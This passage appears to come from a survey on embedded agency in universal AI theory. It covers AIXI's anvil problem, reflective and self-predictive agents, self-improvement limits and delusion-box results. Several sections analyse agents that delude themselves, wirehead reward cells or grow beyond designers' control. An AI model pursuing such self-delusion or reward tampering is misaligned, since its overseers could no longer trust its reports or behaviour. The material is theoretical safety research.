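The agent could still learn while keeping the same ρ, because ρ assigns probabilities to whole histories and the agent learns by applying it to a longer record. Hibbard observes that an agent cannot use its existing ρ to look ahead and judge whether a different one would predict better, and can only look back at what has happened. A knowledge seeker that protected its ρ would therefore also keep any gaps in it. For example, if none of its hypotheses allowed for a fair coin, it would see no reason to add one that did.

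The information-gain version also gains nothing by scrambling its stored beliefs, as long as it scores itself from an accurate record. Both models assume that such a record exists.

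## The falling anvil and agents that model their own actions

The agents in the self-modification models change themselves through special actions that they can recognise. A robot can also change its program by accident, for example by dropping an anvil on the computer that runs it. Critics of AIXI have long worried that it would drop the anvil out of curiosity. None of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world in which it runs on that computer, so it expects to go on choosing actions whatever happens to the machine. If it is unsure what a falling anvil would do, and the answer might help it earn more reward, it may drop one to find out.

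More experience would not obviously help AIXI, as it would a toddler who does something dangerous because it has never seen an accident. AIXI could watch anvils crush many other computers and learn to predict the damage, yet still have no hypothesis under which an anvil falling on its own computer would stop it from thinking.

### Bodies, souls and pain

Orseau replied in the interview with MIRI that the anvil would also destroy the robot's sensors and limbs. Even a dualistic agent can foresee this, and would expect to receive no more information or reward. If the robot's camera and processor are both in its head, this is enough to protect the processor, because the agent will guard it by trying to guard the camera.

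AIXI will not give up any reward to prevent damage that affects only its processor. If heat or a stray voltage corrupts its calculations but leaves its camera and arms intact, AIXI still expects its later choices to be as good as ever. Orseau accepts this limitation.

Hutter gave a different reply in conversations with the computer scientist Cole Wyeth. He pointed out that people believed for centuries that their minds were immaterial souls, yet they mostly avoided crushing their heads. One objection is that pain teaches people to protect their bodies long before they have a theory of the brain. People who cannot feel pain often injure themselves badly. Wyeth thinks engineers could give AIXI something similar by having damage sensors lower its reward. AIXI would learn to avoid the low rewards without representing them as signs of damage.

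### Treating interference as part of the world

Interfering with brains helped people discover that brains do the thinking. If an electrode in someone's brain changes what they do, that is evidence that their decisions have a physical cause. Wyeth and Hutter disagreed for some time about whether AIXI could make the same discovery, then realised they were using different definitions of what AIXI does after an action it would not have chosen.

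Under the usual definition, AIXI accepts whatever actions its record contains and does the best it can from there. Wyeth compares this to a friend who plays a video game badly while AIXI watches, then hands over the controller. The friend's mistakes are not evidence about the rules of the game. Similarly, if an electrode makes the robot pull the left lever when AIXI chose the right one, the record contains a left pull followed by its usual result, so AIXI has nothing unusual to explain.

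Wyeth's modified agent keeps its percepts but ignores the recorded actions. It works out afresh what it would have done at each step, given the percepts up to then:

$$a^*(e)_t=\pi\big(a^*(e)_{<t}\,e_{<t}\big)$$

Here π is AIXI's ordinary policy, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, and e is the sequence of percepts. The agent then chooses its next action as if this recomputed history were the real one. Orseau and Ring had suggested much the same calculation to detect forged memories, but here it exposes interference. If the robot's camera shows its own arm, the history now reads "chose right, saw the arm pull left", which needs an explanation. The hypothesis that a faulty wire diverts commands is an ordinary one for AIXI, because the wire is part of the environment.

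Wyeth proved an equivalence that makes this precise. Let f be a rule, possibly involving chance, that turns the action the agent chose into the action it actually performs. Let μ be the true world, and let $\mu_f$ be a world that includes the interference, so that it takes in chosen actions, alters them by f and responds to the altered ones. Then for every sequence of percepts,

$$\sum_{a'_{1:t}}\mu^{\,f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}\big(a'e_{1:t}\big)=\mu_f^{\,\pi}\big(a^*(e)\,e_{1:t}\big)$$

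The left side is the probability that the modified agent, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, receives these percepts in the true world while f interferes with its actions, summed over all the actions a′ it might end up performing. The right side is the probability that ordinary AIXI receives the same percepts in $\mu_f$, where nothing interferes with it. The two agents therefore earn the same expected reward. If μ and f are computable, $\mu_f$ is in AIXI's hypothesis class, so the modified agent handles tampering with its brain as well as AIXI handles any other unusual feature of its environment.

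Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 and the right lever gives 1, but a faulty wire turns one in four choices of "right" into a left pull. Choosing "right" is then worth 0.875 on average. A mechanic offers to bypass the wire in exchange for 0.1 reward per pull, which would raise the value to 0.9. The modified agent accepts once it has learned about the fault. Ordinary AIXI declines because every right pull in its record gave 1 and it expects its next choice of "right" to result in a right pull.

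Wyeth extends the argument from faulty wires to anvils informally. Before giving the robot powerful arms, engineers would let it study the outside world and interfere harmlessly with its processor. The agent would learn how physical events in the processor alter its actions, and infer that dropping an anvil on the processor would alter them permanently and perhaps end its rewards forever. It would then strongly prefer not to drop one. Wyeth regards this argument as solid only if someone has built a very good approximation of AIXI.

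The theorem is also limited to interference with actions. The agent must still remember its percepts and recompute its past choices without error, even though its processor has just been damaged.

Wyeth names further gaps. An approximation of AIXI improves with more computing power, so it might mistake its earlier, poorer choices for interference. It could then conclude that acquiring more computing power reduces interference, although Wyeth could not prove that this would happen. The agent can discover that it is physical only by observing how tampering affects its performance, and perhaps never by noticing that computers exist. It also cannot draw conclusions about the world from its own existence in it.

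### One distribution for actions and percepts

Wyeth and Hutter also looked for a solid proof of the common claim that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, but found none. They analysed the most direct way of embedding it, which others had usually assumed would fail. AIXI's ordinary hypotheses take its actions as given and predict only percepts. Their "joint AIXI" uses a single universal distribution $\xi_U$ to predict the whole sequence of actions and percepts.

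This changes how the agent learns. When joint AIXI considers action a after history h, it gives hypothesis $\nu_i$, which had prior weight $w_i$, the weight

$$w_i(ha)=\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha)}{\xi_U(ha)}$$

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight by predicting the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Suppose a closed drawer holds one marble, and the agent can press a button that is not connected to anything. The agent has two equally likely hypotheses: either the marble is white and the agent presses the button with probability 0.9, or the marble is black and the agent presses it with probability 0.1. When evaluating the button press, joint AIXI raises the probability of a white marble from 0.5 to 0.9, whereas ordinary AIXI leaves it at 0.5. Philosophers call joint AIXI's approach evidential decision theory because it evaluates an action by treating it as evidence about the world.

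AIXI is harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so joint AIXI's actions need not follow any of its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter therefore considered the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They used a very simple world where every percept copies the action before it. A theorem that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane proved in 2011 implies that some action sequences prevent joint AIXI from ever learning this pattern. The adversary uses the agent's predictions to choose each action, and ensures that infinitely often the agent assigns the correct percept a probability well below 1.

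The failure is serious because the errors multiply. If the joint predictor keeps returning to a probability of 0.9, the total probability it assigns to the correct percepts falls below one in a million after 132 such steps and keeps falling towards zero (Theorem 7). But if ordinary AIXI starts by giving the copying world a weight of one in a million, the total probability it assigns to the correct percepts never falls below that. So the joint distribution is not guaranteed to assign even a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's usual mixture assigns (Theorem 8).

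A small correction removes the problem in deterministic environments. The joint distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the agent divides each probability by their sum, its forecasts of the next percept become correct in the limit, whatever actions the adversary chooses (Theorem 11). This holds for every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, provided the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to stochastic environments, but the question is open.

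The correction also affects the anvil problem. Martin, Everitt and Hutter had interpreted the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Dividing by the sum removes this estimate, so the corrected agent loses one of the few ways AIXI can represent its own death.

Neither theorem shows what joint AIXI would do if it chose its own actions. No computer program could produce the adversary's sequence, and joint AIXI may never produce one like it. For example, if the copied percept is also the reward, action 1 gives a reward of 1 and action 0 gives a reward of 0. An agent that settled on action 1 would then generate an endless string of ones, which a universal predictor learns easily. The positive theorem is also limited, because it covers only the actions the agent takes and doesn't guarantee how quickly the forecasts improve.

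Wyeth and Hutter mention a variant that still uses hypotheses about whole sequences, but scores each hypothesis only by how well it predicted the percepts, given the actions. This variant always assigns at least a fixed fraction of the probability that ordinary AIXI does, so it can learn the copying world. Pressing the green button would then leave the probability of a white marble at 0.5.

### Oracles that can answer questions about themselves

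Another way to deal with the mismatch is to enlarge the hypothesis class until the agent fits inside it. MIRI researchers did this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same device. Given a program, an input and a threshold p, the oracle answers yes if the program outputs 1 with a probability above p, and no if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

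Letting the oracle answer randomly prevents a paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, the only case in which random answers are allowed.

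With such an oracle, the best predictor over a class of oracle-using programs is itself in the class. Reflective AIXI plans with this predictor, so it can consider worlds that contain reflective AIXI. The oracle is uncomputable, but *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) explains how a program can approximate it. The program builds longer and longer lists of approximate answers and backtracks when it cannot extend a list consistently, and the answers eventually stop changing. Wyeth and Hutter point out that this is a better result than anyone has shown for exact AIXI. But there are many reflective oracles and none is obviously the right one, so there is a family of reflective AIXIs.

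Reflection also solves the copying problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved that the reflective predictor learns any computable rule that governs only some of the symbols in a sequence, no matter how an adversary chooses the rest. This holds even if the rule involves chance, a case that remains open for the ordinary predictor.

The proof compares the predictor with a rival hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. The rival can use those forecasts and still belong to the reflective class, so the predictor gives it some weight, which limits how much worse than the rival the predictor can do. Ordinary universal prediction can't use this comparison because its forecasts are too hard for any of its own hypotheses to compute. If describing the rule takes 100 bits, including a fixed overhead, the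 expected number of forecasts that miss by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500.

If the free symbols are actions and the governed symbols are percepts, Kusum's theorem implies that a reflective joint predictor would learn how a computable environment responds to whatever the agent does. It implies nothing about which actions the agent would choose.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, bring the agent into its own hypotheses by another route. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two sets of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about its own policy. It updates the second by watching what it does. The value it gives to an action a is

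$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\pi}\omega(\pi\mid h)\sum_{\nu}w(\nu\mid h)\,Q^{\pi}_{\nu}(h,a)$$

where ω(π | h) is the probability that its own policy is π, w(ν | h) is the probability that its environment is ν, and $Q^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of taking action a in ν and then following π. Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest value. AIXI's formula contains a maximum for each future turn, while Self-AIXI optimises only the current action and forecasts the rest of its behaviour. A chess player does something similar by choosing a good move without calculating the whole game, trusting to play as well as usual later.

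Each choice is at least as good as the forecast behaviour, and the forecast then takes that choice into account, so the agent can keep improving. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's under some further conditions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among those it considers. They left open which sets of policies meet this condition, but Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective oracles make such a set easy to find. In small experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI did better than an approximation of AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

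AIXI assumes that it will act optimally later, whereas Self-AIXI has to learn how it will act. Self-AIXI can therefore consider the possibility that it will behave sensibly until its processor overheats and erratically afterwards. If it had seen this happen to itself, it would presumably try to avoid overheating. But it initially assumes that its policy and its environment are independent, so it would learn nothing about itself from watching other computers break.

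*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* removes this independence. Its agents hold beliefs about "universes", each of which describes an environment together with the agent in it. Because the prior favours short descriptions, a universe whose agents work in similar ways gets more weight than one that needs a separate description for each agent. An agent can therefore treat its own actions as evidence about other agents, and vice versa. By the same reasoning, an agent that had watched anvils destroy many computers like its own should suspect that an anvil would destroy its own too. This is an extrapolation from the theory, and nobody appears to have proved it for any of these agents.

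The framework's main results concern how agents deal with other agents. Suppose two identical copies play a game in which each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 5 and its partner 0. An agent that treats its partner's choice as fixed will defect, since defecting scores more whatever the partner does. An embedded agent that knows its partner is a copy expects the partner to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. The authors combine reflective oracles with self-prediction to design agents whose hypotheses include the true universe, so their predictions of one another converge to the truth. They also prove that these agents' behaviour approaches a new kind of equilibrium, in which each agent does nearly the best it can given its beliefs about the universe, including any similarity between itself and the others.

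Genewein and colleagues think this solves two of AIXI's problems, that it is absent from its own hypotheses and that it cannot consider other agents of its kind. But joint AIXI, reflective AIXI, Self-AIXI and the new embedded agents all still assume unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this a serious limitation of reflective AIXI, because it is unclear how an agent that already computes without limit would treat a chance to improve itself. AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation that announced its launch in July 2026, still listed as an open question how best to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

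Wyeth has since suggested that such questions may matter less in practice. *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) observes that self-improvement in current AI looks more like faster software engineering than a program rewriting itself. That may be right about how AI develops, but a robot that can reach its own processor still faces the anvil problem.

### An untested anvil is an open question

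AIXI will drop an anvil only if it expects what it learns to increase its reward, whereas a knowledge-seeking agent values the knowledge itself. Pain would not deter the knowledge seeker, because it treats a low reward as just another observation, one it values if it is new.

The information-gain version avoids traps it has reason to expect. If the agent is dualistic, it sees an anvil as a trap only if the anvil threatens its sensors or limbs. Suppose its processor sits in a metal cabinet across the room, and the agent thinks an anvil is equally likely to dent the cabinet or flatten it. Dropping the anvil then looks to the agent like a safe experiment that would yield one bit of information.

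Wyeth's modification would help a knowledge seeker less than it helps AIXI. The agent could learn that blows to the cabinet interfere with its actions, but interference in the theorem changes only the actions, and percepts keep arriving. The agent would therefore expect a blow to take away its choice of experiments, which is a real loss, but not its supply of data. It would also have reason to provoke some interference, because it doesn't know the rule f, and every harmless jolt to the cabinet would teach it more about how its processor works. This follows from the definitions, but nobody has studied such an agent.

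A theorem by Cohen and colleagues about asymptotically optimal reward seekers implies that even an agent that fully understands the danger may drop the anvil if it explores thoroughly enough. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly the maximum reward forever.

The proof supposes that such an agent stops trying something, such as jumping off roofs, after ten attempts. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward for ever after the eleventh jump. In that world the agent would always fall short of the best achievable reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore keep trying everything it can do for as long as opportunities keep arising. If each jump has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 459 jumps is below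 1 per cent, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero.

The agent can avoid destroying itself only if it runs out of opportunities to do so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if it can no longer reach any situation where it could destroy itself, much as hospitals sometimes take pens away from patients at risk of self-harm. One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

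AIXI avoids this because it can decide to stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5, and another gives nothing until some unknown time, then 1 from then on. The agent initially assigns a 50 per cent chance to the second action never giving a reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 and values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the second action once at the start has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward has dropped to about 1 per cent. Another attempt then has a value of at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again and may miss a higher reward for the rest of its life.

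Two of the three agents in Cohen and colleagues' review explore exactly as the information-gain knowledge seeker does, by maximising the expected change in their beliefs. The theorem applies to them because they alternate this with seeking reward, in a way that guarantees near-optimal reward in the long run. A pure knowledge seeker has no such guarantee and can leave a dangerous question until last, so the theorem does not apply to it. But the theorem does show that including the brain in the hypothesis class removes only one reason for dropping the anvil. An agent might still drop it to be sure of what would happen, and so might a dualistic agent that correctly expects the anvil to destroy it.

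Cohen and colleagues' own solution is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, perhaps a human, choose its exploratory actions. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to hand over control. They prove that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. A knowledge seeker that explored only in this way would be as safe as its mentor, but it could run only the experiments the mentor was willing to try.

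### Evidence from one's own actions

Nobody appears to have re-derived Ring and Orseau's delusion-box result for a reflective or joint agent. The recent papers on these agents deal with prediction, games and decision theory.

The original argument does not depend on what produces the display, so it probably also applies to a reflective agent that takes its own actions as given. A reflective oracle does give the box a new source of noise, because a program like the contrary one above acts as a fair coin. However, only the entropy-seeking version of the agent would keep watching that noise.

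Orseau's argument that knowledge cannot be faked does not protect a joint agent, which is uncertain about its own actions and treats them as evidence, so it can create evidence by acting. With the marble in the closed drawer, pressing the green button moves the agent from even odds to 90 per cent confidence that the marble is white, an information gain of 0.53 bits. If its hypotheses treat each press as a separate event, three presses make it 99.9 per cent confident and yield 0.985 of the one bit available, even though the drawer is still closed and the marble may be black.

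An action can be genuine evidence, for example if the engineers put white marbles in the drawers of robots they had built to like green buttons. But this agent presses the button to gain information, and neither of its hypotheses accounts for that motive. It has deluded itself without using a delusion box or altering its sensors or memory.

The mistake may be temporary. Opening the drawer is still worth 0.015 bits, so the agent will look inside once no other action is worth more. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, it will also learn to predict its own button presses, and will then gain no new information from them. Wyeth and Hutter's variant would avoid the mistake from the start, because it ignores the agent's actions when judging hypotheses. A knowledge seeker built that way would learn nothing from pressing the button, so it would have to open the drawer to gain information.

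## Agents computed by their own environment

Joint AIXI, reflective AIXI and Self-AIXI can all consider the possibility that they are part of the world, but something outside the world still computes them. In "Space-Time Embedded Intelligence", Orseau and Ring also define an agent that the environment itself computes.

### Moving the agent into the world

Orseau and Ring started from two earlier ideas. Shane Legg had scored a policy by the total reward it can expect across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight. AIXI gets the highest score, but Legg's measure doesn't account for how much time and memory an agent uses. Stuart Russell had asked which program is best for a particular machine. In his setup, the machine runs the program for a fixed slice of time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has not chosen an action by then, the machine takes a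 default action and lets the program continue.

Combining the two ideas gives an agent with a limited number of computing steps and bits of memory. Its policy π_t reads the latest observation, then outputs an action a and the policy that will replace it:

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big]$$

Here h is the history so far, h′ is the history after the action and the next observation, ρ predicts observations, u is the utility function and γ_t is the weight of step t. The policy reads only the latest observation, so it can keep information only by writing it into its successor. No program can find the best policy in general, but the best policy would itself run on the machine.

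The next stage is the agent already described, whose code and memory the environment can overwrite while an outside oracle runs the code:

$$V(\pi_t,h)=\sum_{a}\pi_t(a)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid ha)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h')+V(\pi_{t+1},h')\big]$$

The environment now returns the agent's next policy instead of an observation. There is no separate channel for observations, because the environment can write anything the agent would observe into the agent's memory.

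In the last stage, the environment does the computing too. The agent is then a stretch of the world's memory, and π_t is whatever that stretch contains at step t:

$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The equation no longer contains an action. The agent acts only in the sense that its present contents affect what the world computes next. The only choice left is the initial contents π₁, which the designer picks to maximize V, subject to a length limit. The equation needs no time limit because the world determines how fast the agent computes. The length limit applies only at the start, so the agent may grow later. It may also improve its own hardware, an effect that AIXI can neither predict nor control.

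### An agent with a heart

Orseau and Ring illustrate the last stage with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At every step, the same rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The agent begins as a square of cells, part of which forms a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 at every step while the heart keeps its pattern, and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can enter from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the initial square whose heart survives longest on average.

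Slow computation can lower an agent's value even though the equation has no term for computation time. A glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so an agent that detects one five cells from its heart has about 20 steps to respond. If the agent takes 30 steps to calculate the perfect evasion, it will lose its heart, and a plain wall that calculates nothing might do better. Suppose the steps have weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on. A wall that gives the heart a 99 per cent chance of surviving each step has a value of about 0.92, while a slow pattern that gives it a 95 per cent chance has a value of about 0.69.

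The wall contains no description of a heart or of survival. The utility function is part of the definition that selects the initial pattern, and Orseau and Ring point out that the pattern itself need not represent it. A more sophisticated pattern might have its own goal, such as keeping gliders away, and would still win if pursuing that goal kept the heart intact.

Everitt and colleagues' question of whether an agent would replace its utility function may therefore not apply. The wall has no utility function to replace, and nobody could work out from its contents what the designer wanted.

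The agent's heart may drift out of its original square, or the agent may merge with its surroundings, and π_t is then just the part of the world that the utility function takes as input. That part can even be the whole grid, for instance if utility depends on the total number of living cells. Orseau and Ring see it as an advantage of their framework that people can ask where an agent ends, what it means for an agent to die, and which kinds of world would be likely to produce one.

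### Is the theory too general?

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. They think more highly of reflective AIXI. Hibbard calls the framework elegant but objects that nothing in it determines the numerical values of ρ, and without them nobody can calculate which initial pattern is best. Orseau and Ring admit that people know far too little about ρ, which for a real agent is the universe.

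Orseau had already answered similar critics in the 2013 interview with MIRI. Some worried that an arbitrary block of bits loses the essence of an agent, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. Orseau replied that the real world is like that too, since an AI that had split itself among many computers and robots would be hard to identify as a single entity. He said "don't blame the framework, blame the real world" to those who found the framework too difficult to use.

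This defends the model's realism, but Wyeth and Hutter question what anyone can derive from it. They have a point, because the 2012 paper proves nothing about how its best agent would behave. The model is more useful for checking other theories. If a claim about agents makes no sense in the model, the claim probably depends on some separation between agent and world.

Self-reference is a more technical difficulty. An embedded agent working out the consequences of its actions must also work out its own calculation. Orseau and Ring avoid this problem by evaluating every candidate agent from outside and selecting the best one. The selected agent deals with self-reference only as far as that is worthwhile. But a self-improving agent has to choose its next version from inside. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares studied a cautious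 agent of this kind, which departs from a safe default action only if it has a formal proof that the alternative is at least as good.

Suppose this agent wants to hand control to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same axioms. To approve the change, it has to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove even its own consistency, so the agent cannot approve an obviously safe successor.

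If the designers add trust in the successor as an axiom, the system becomes inconsistent and can justify terrible decisions. For example, an agent may want to press a button eventually, no matter when. It can reason that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a good argument for waiting longer. Every later version reasons the same way, so none ever presses it.

Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. One gives each version weaker axioms than its predecessor, so an agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times. The other allows unlimited rewrites but covers only claims that someone could check step by step, such as that the agent has not destroyed the world by a given time. Orseau and Ring's definition remains valid, but an agent inside the world may be unable to apply it to itself.

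### Can such an agent use a delusion box?

The original delusion box needed two observations, one that the world produced and one that the agent received. Orseau and Ring's last equation has no observations for the box to alter. It has only the contents of a window, and everything that affects those contents is part of the world.

In the Game of Life, a designer could still mark four cells in a two-by-two block as the agent's reward signal and set utility to 1 whenever all four are alive. A block of four live cells never changes unless something hits it, so an excellent initial pattern would have the four cells alive from the start, with a wall around them. This looks like wireheading, but the model doesn't specify anything else the cells should have reported on. To call this self-delusion, someone must also specify which cells are sensors and which part of the world they are meant to measure.

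The knowledge seeker's objective is easier to carry over, although Orseau and Ring do not do so. Let the utility of a window's history be minus its probability, given the initial pattern. Suppose the rules of the grid are known and a glider may or may not be approaching from each of three directions, giving eight surroundings that are all equally likely. If every glider leaves a mark on the pattern, the resulting history has a probability of 1/8 and a utility of −0.125. If the pattern instead seals itself off and generates an elaborate sequence of its own, the history has a utility of −1, because the sequence follows from the initial pattern and is the same in all eight surroundings.

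The original result thus seems to hold without a box, a protected memory or even an action. But an empty window also scores −0.125 because the gliders pass through it, even though nothing in it learns. The film is worthless only because ρ already assigns it a probability of 1, so whoever evaluates the patterns must know the outcome of every computation in them. Logical omniscience is now assumed in the equation that selects the agent instead of in the agent itself. A learner that scores itself is limited by its own computing power.

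### A learner in a bigger world

In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied such learners. They wanted to capture the idea that the world always exceeds an agent's capacity, so the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. Like Orseau and Ring, they placed the agent in a world that computes it, but they also assumed the world is local, meaning that over a short time each part depends only on its neighbours. In the Game of Life, for example, a cell's next state depends on itself and the 8 cells around it, and its state two steps ahead depends on itself and the 24 cells around it.

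They define an embedded automaton as a finite patch of this world with input cells, output cells and an internal state. One rule computes the output from the input and the internal state, and another computes the next internal state. In a neural network, the internal state would include the parameters, and the second rule would be the learning algorithm. The world's ordinary dynamics carry out both rules.

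Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the input cells form the whole boundary of the internal state, the automaton is equivalent to an ordinary agent acting in a partly observable world. This restores the distinction between agent and environment, but only as a description of one part of the world. A falling anvil would count as an input with a drastic effect on the internal state. A finite patch also has a finite number of states, so one made of ten two-valued cells that receives only its own output must start repeating itself within 1,024 steps.

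They propose that such an agent should seek *interactivity*, which is high when its future behaviour is complex but its past experience makes that behaviour predictable. Behaviour b includes both inputs and outputs. The measure uses algorithmic complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a sequence:

$$I_T=K(b_{t:t+T-1})-K(b_{t:t+T-1}\mid b_{0:t-1})$$

The next table gives approximate values for 1,000 bits of future behaviour, leaving out the few bits needed for very short programs.

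| Future behaviour | Complexity | Complexity given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New coin tosses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| A replay of 1,000 earlier coin tosses | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| The binary digits of π | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The digits of π score nothing because a short program can produce them, and K does not count how long the program runs. So on this exact measure, an agent gains nothing by calculating something that is hard to predict only because it takes a lot of computation.

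By Theorem 1, an agent's greatest possible interactivity lies between αC and C, up to constants, where C is the agent's capacity and α is a fraction below 1. The proof of the lower bound constructs an agent that uses part of its capacity to simulate a smaller automaton and the rest to store its history.

The proof of the upper limit on interactivity assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour, but that behaviour includes the inputs the agent receives. A world that repeatedly played a very long recording of coin tosses would apparently give even a tiny agent high interactivity. The upper limit is better supported for an agent that observes only its own outputs.

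### An agent that watches only itself

Since algorithmic complexity is uncomputable, Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the errors of a predictor that belongs to the agent. The agent plans a sequence of actions and compares how well two copies of its predictor would forecast them. One copy stays frozen, and the other keeps learning as the sequence unfolds. If δ is the prediction error at each step, the agent's score is

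$$\hat I_T=\sum_{k}\big(\delta_k^2(\text{frozen})-\delta_k^2(\text{learning})\big)$$

In their version, the predictor estimates a discounted sum of all future behaviour. To illustrate the score, consider a simpler predictor that guesses a single number, starting with 0, and moves its guess halfway towards each number the agent outputs. If the agent outputs 1, 1, 1, 1, the frozen copy's squared errors add up to 4 and the learning copy's to about 1.33, so the score is 2.67. If the agent outputs 1, −1, 1, −1, the totals are 4 and 6.70, and the score is −2.70, because the learning copy moves its guess towards each number just before the sign flips. If the agent outputs four zeros, the score is 0.

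Once the predictor has moved its guess close to 1, further 1s add almost nothing to the score. The agent then has to find something else that its predictor gets wrong now but can soon get right. Theorem 2 states that an agent seeking this kind of interactivity is limited by its capacity and performs worse if it stops learning. If its predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If its policy stops changing, a predictor can learn its actions once and for all.

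Lewandowski and colleagues experimented with an agent that had no external world and observed only its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network turned each action into the next, and a linear predictor forecast the results. At every step, the program planned ten actions ahead, adjusted the policy to raise the score, took one action and updated the predictor.

The researchers compared two kinds of policy network. Deep linear networks have several layers that only multiply and add. ReLU networks also set negative numbers to zero between layers, which lets them compute far more complicated functions.

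The deep linear networks sustained their interactivity. Their actions formed waves that changed over time, so a fixed linear rule could predict a short stretch, but only a predictor that kept learning could predict the whole sequence. Adding layers raised interactivity considerably, while widening them raised it only slightly. The ReLU networks' interactivity collapsed, and their actions had no predictable structure.

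The advantage of depth is surprising at first, because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. According to Lewandowski and colleagues, the extra layers let the network change its linear rule more quickly. They tested at most four layers. The training method works back through ten planned steps, so training four layers is like training forty, and they say the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed. The experiment shows that some networks can keep generating learnable behaviour, but leaves open whether ReLU networks could do so with better training.

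### Novelty that a learner makes for itself

Orseau's claim that knowledge cannot be faked appears to require the agent to be logically omniscient, as the example of a delusion box showing the digits of π suggested. The experiment with deep linear networks also shows that a bounded learner can, without outside information, keep producing experience that it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict.

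Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give a theoretical account of how computation can produce something to learn. They consider an observer with limited computing time and ask which program P* gives it the shortest total description of some data X:

$$\underbrace{|P^*|}_{\text{epiplexity}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\log 1/P^*(X)]}_{\text{time-bounded entropy}}$$

The length of the program, called epiplexity, measures how much structure the observer can learn from the data. The remainder still looks random to the observer. Running a deterministic program on some data adds hardly any information beyond the program's length for an observer with unlimited computing power, but it can add a great deal for an observer with limited computing power.

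One example is a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers believe such generators exist but have not proved it. Finzi and colleagues prove that stretching k bits to n bits raises the time-bounded entropy by nearly n − k bits, while the epiplexity stays almost constant (Theorems 12 and 9). If a generator turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the result looks like about a million coin tosses to a fast program, which can learn almost nothing from it.

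Other programs also produce structure. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a simple rule. Each cell's next state depended only on its current state and those of its two immediate neighbours. The results differed greatly between rules of the same length.

| Rule | Progress in training | Apparent randomness | Learnable structure |
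|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Fast, then complete | Little | Little |
| 30 | None | Maximal | None |
| 54 | Slow but continuing | Moderate | Much |

Suppose a bounded agent could program its delusion box to show any of these. Rule 30 would act as another noisy television, but rule 54 would keep rewarding an agent that values learning for as long as its predictions improved. Rewarding information gain instead of surprise would thus protect a bounded learner from noise, but not from structured material it had generated itself.

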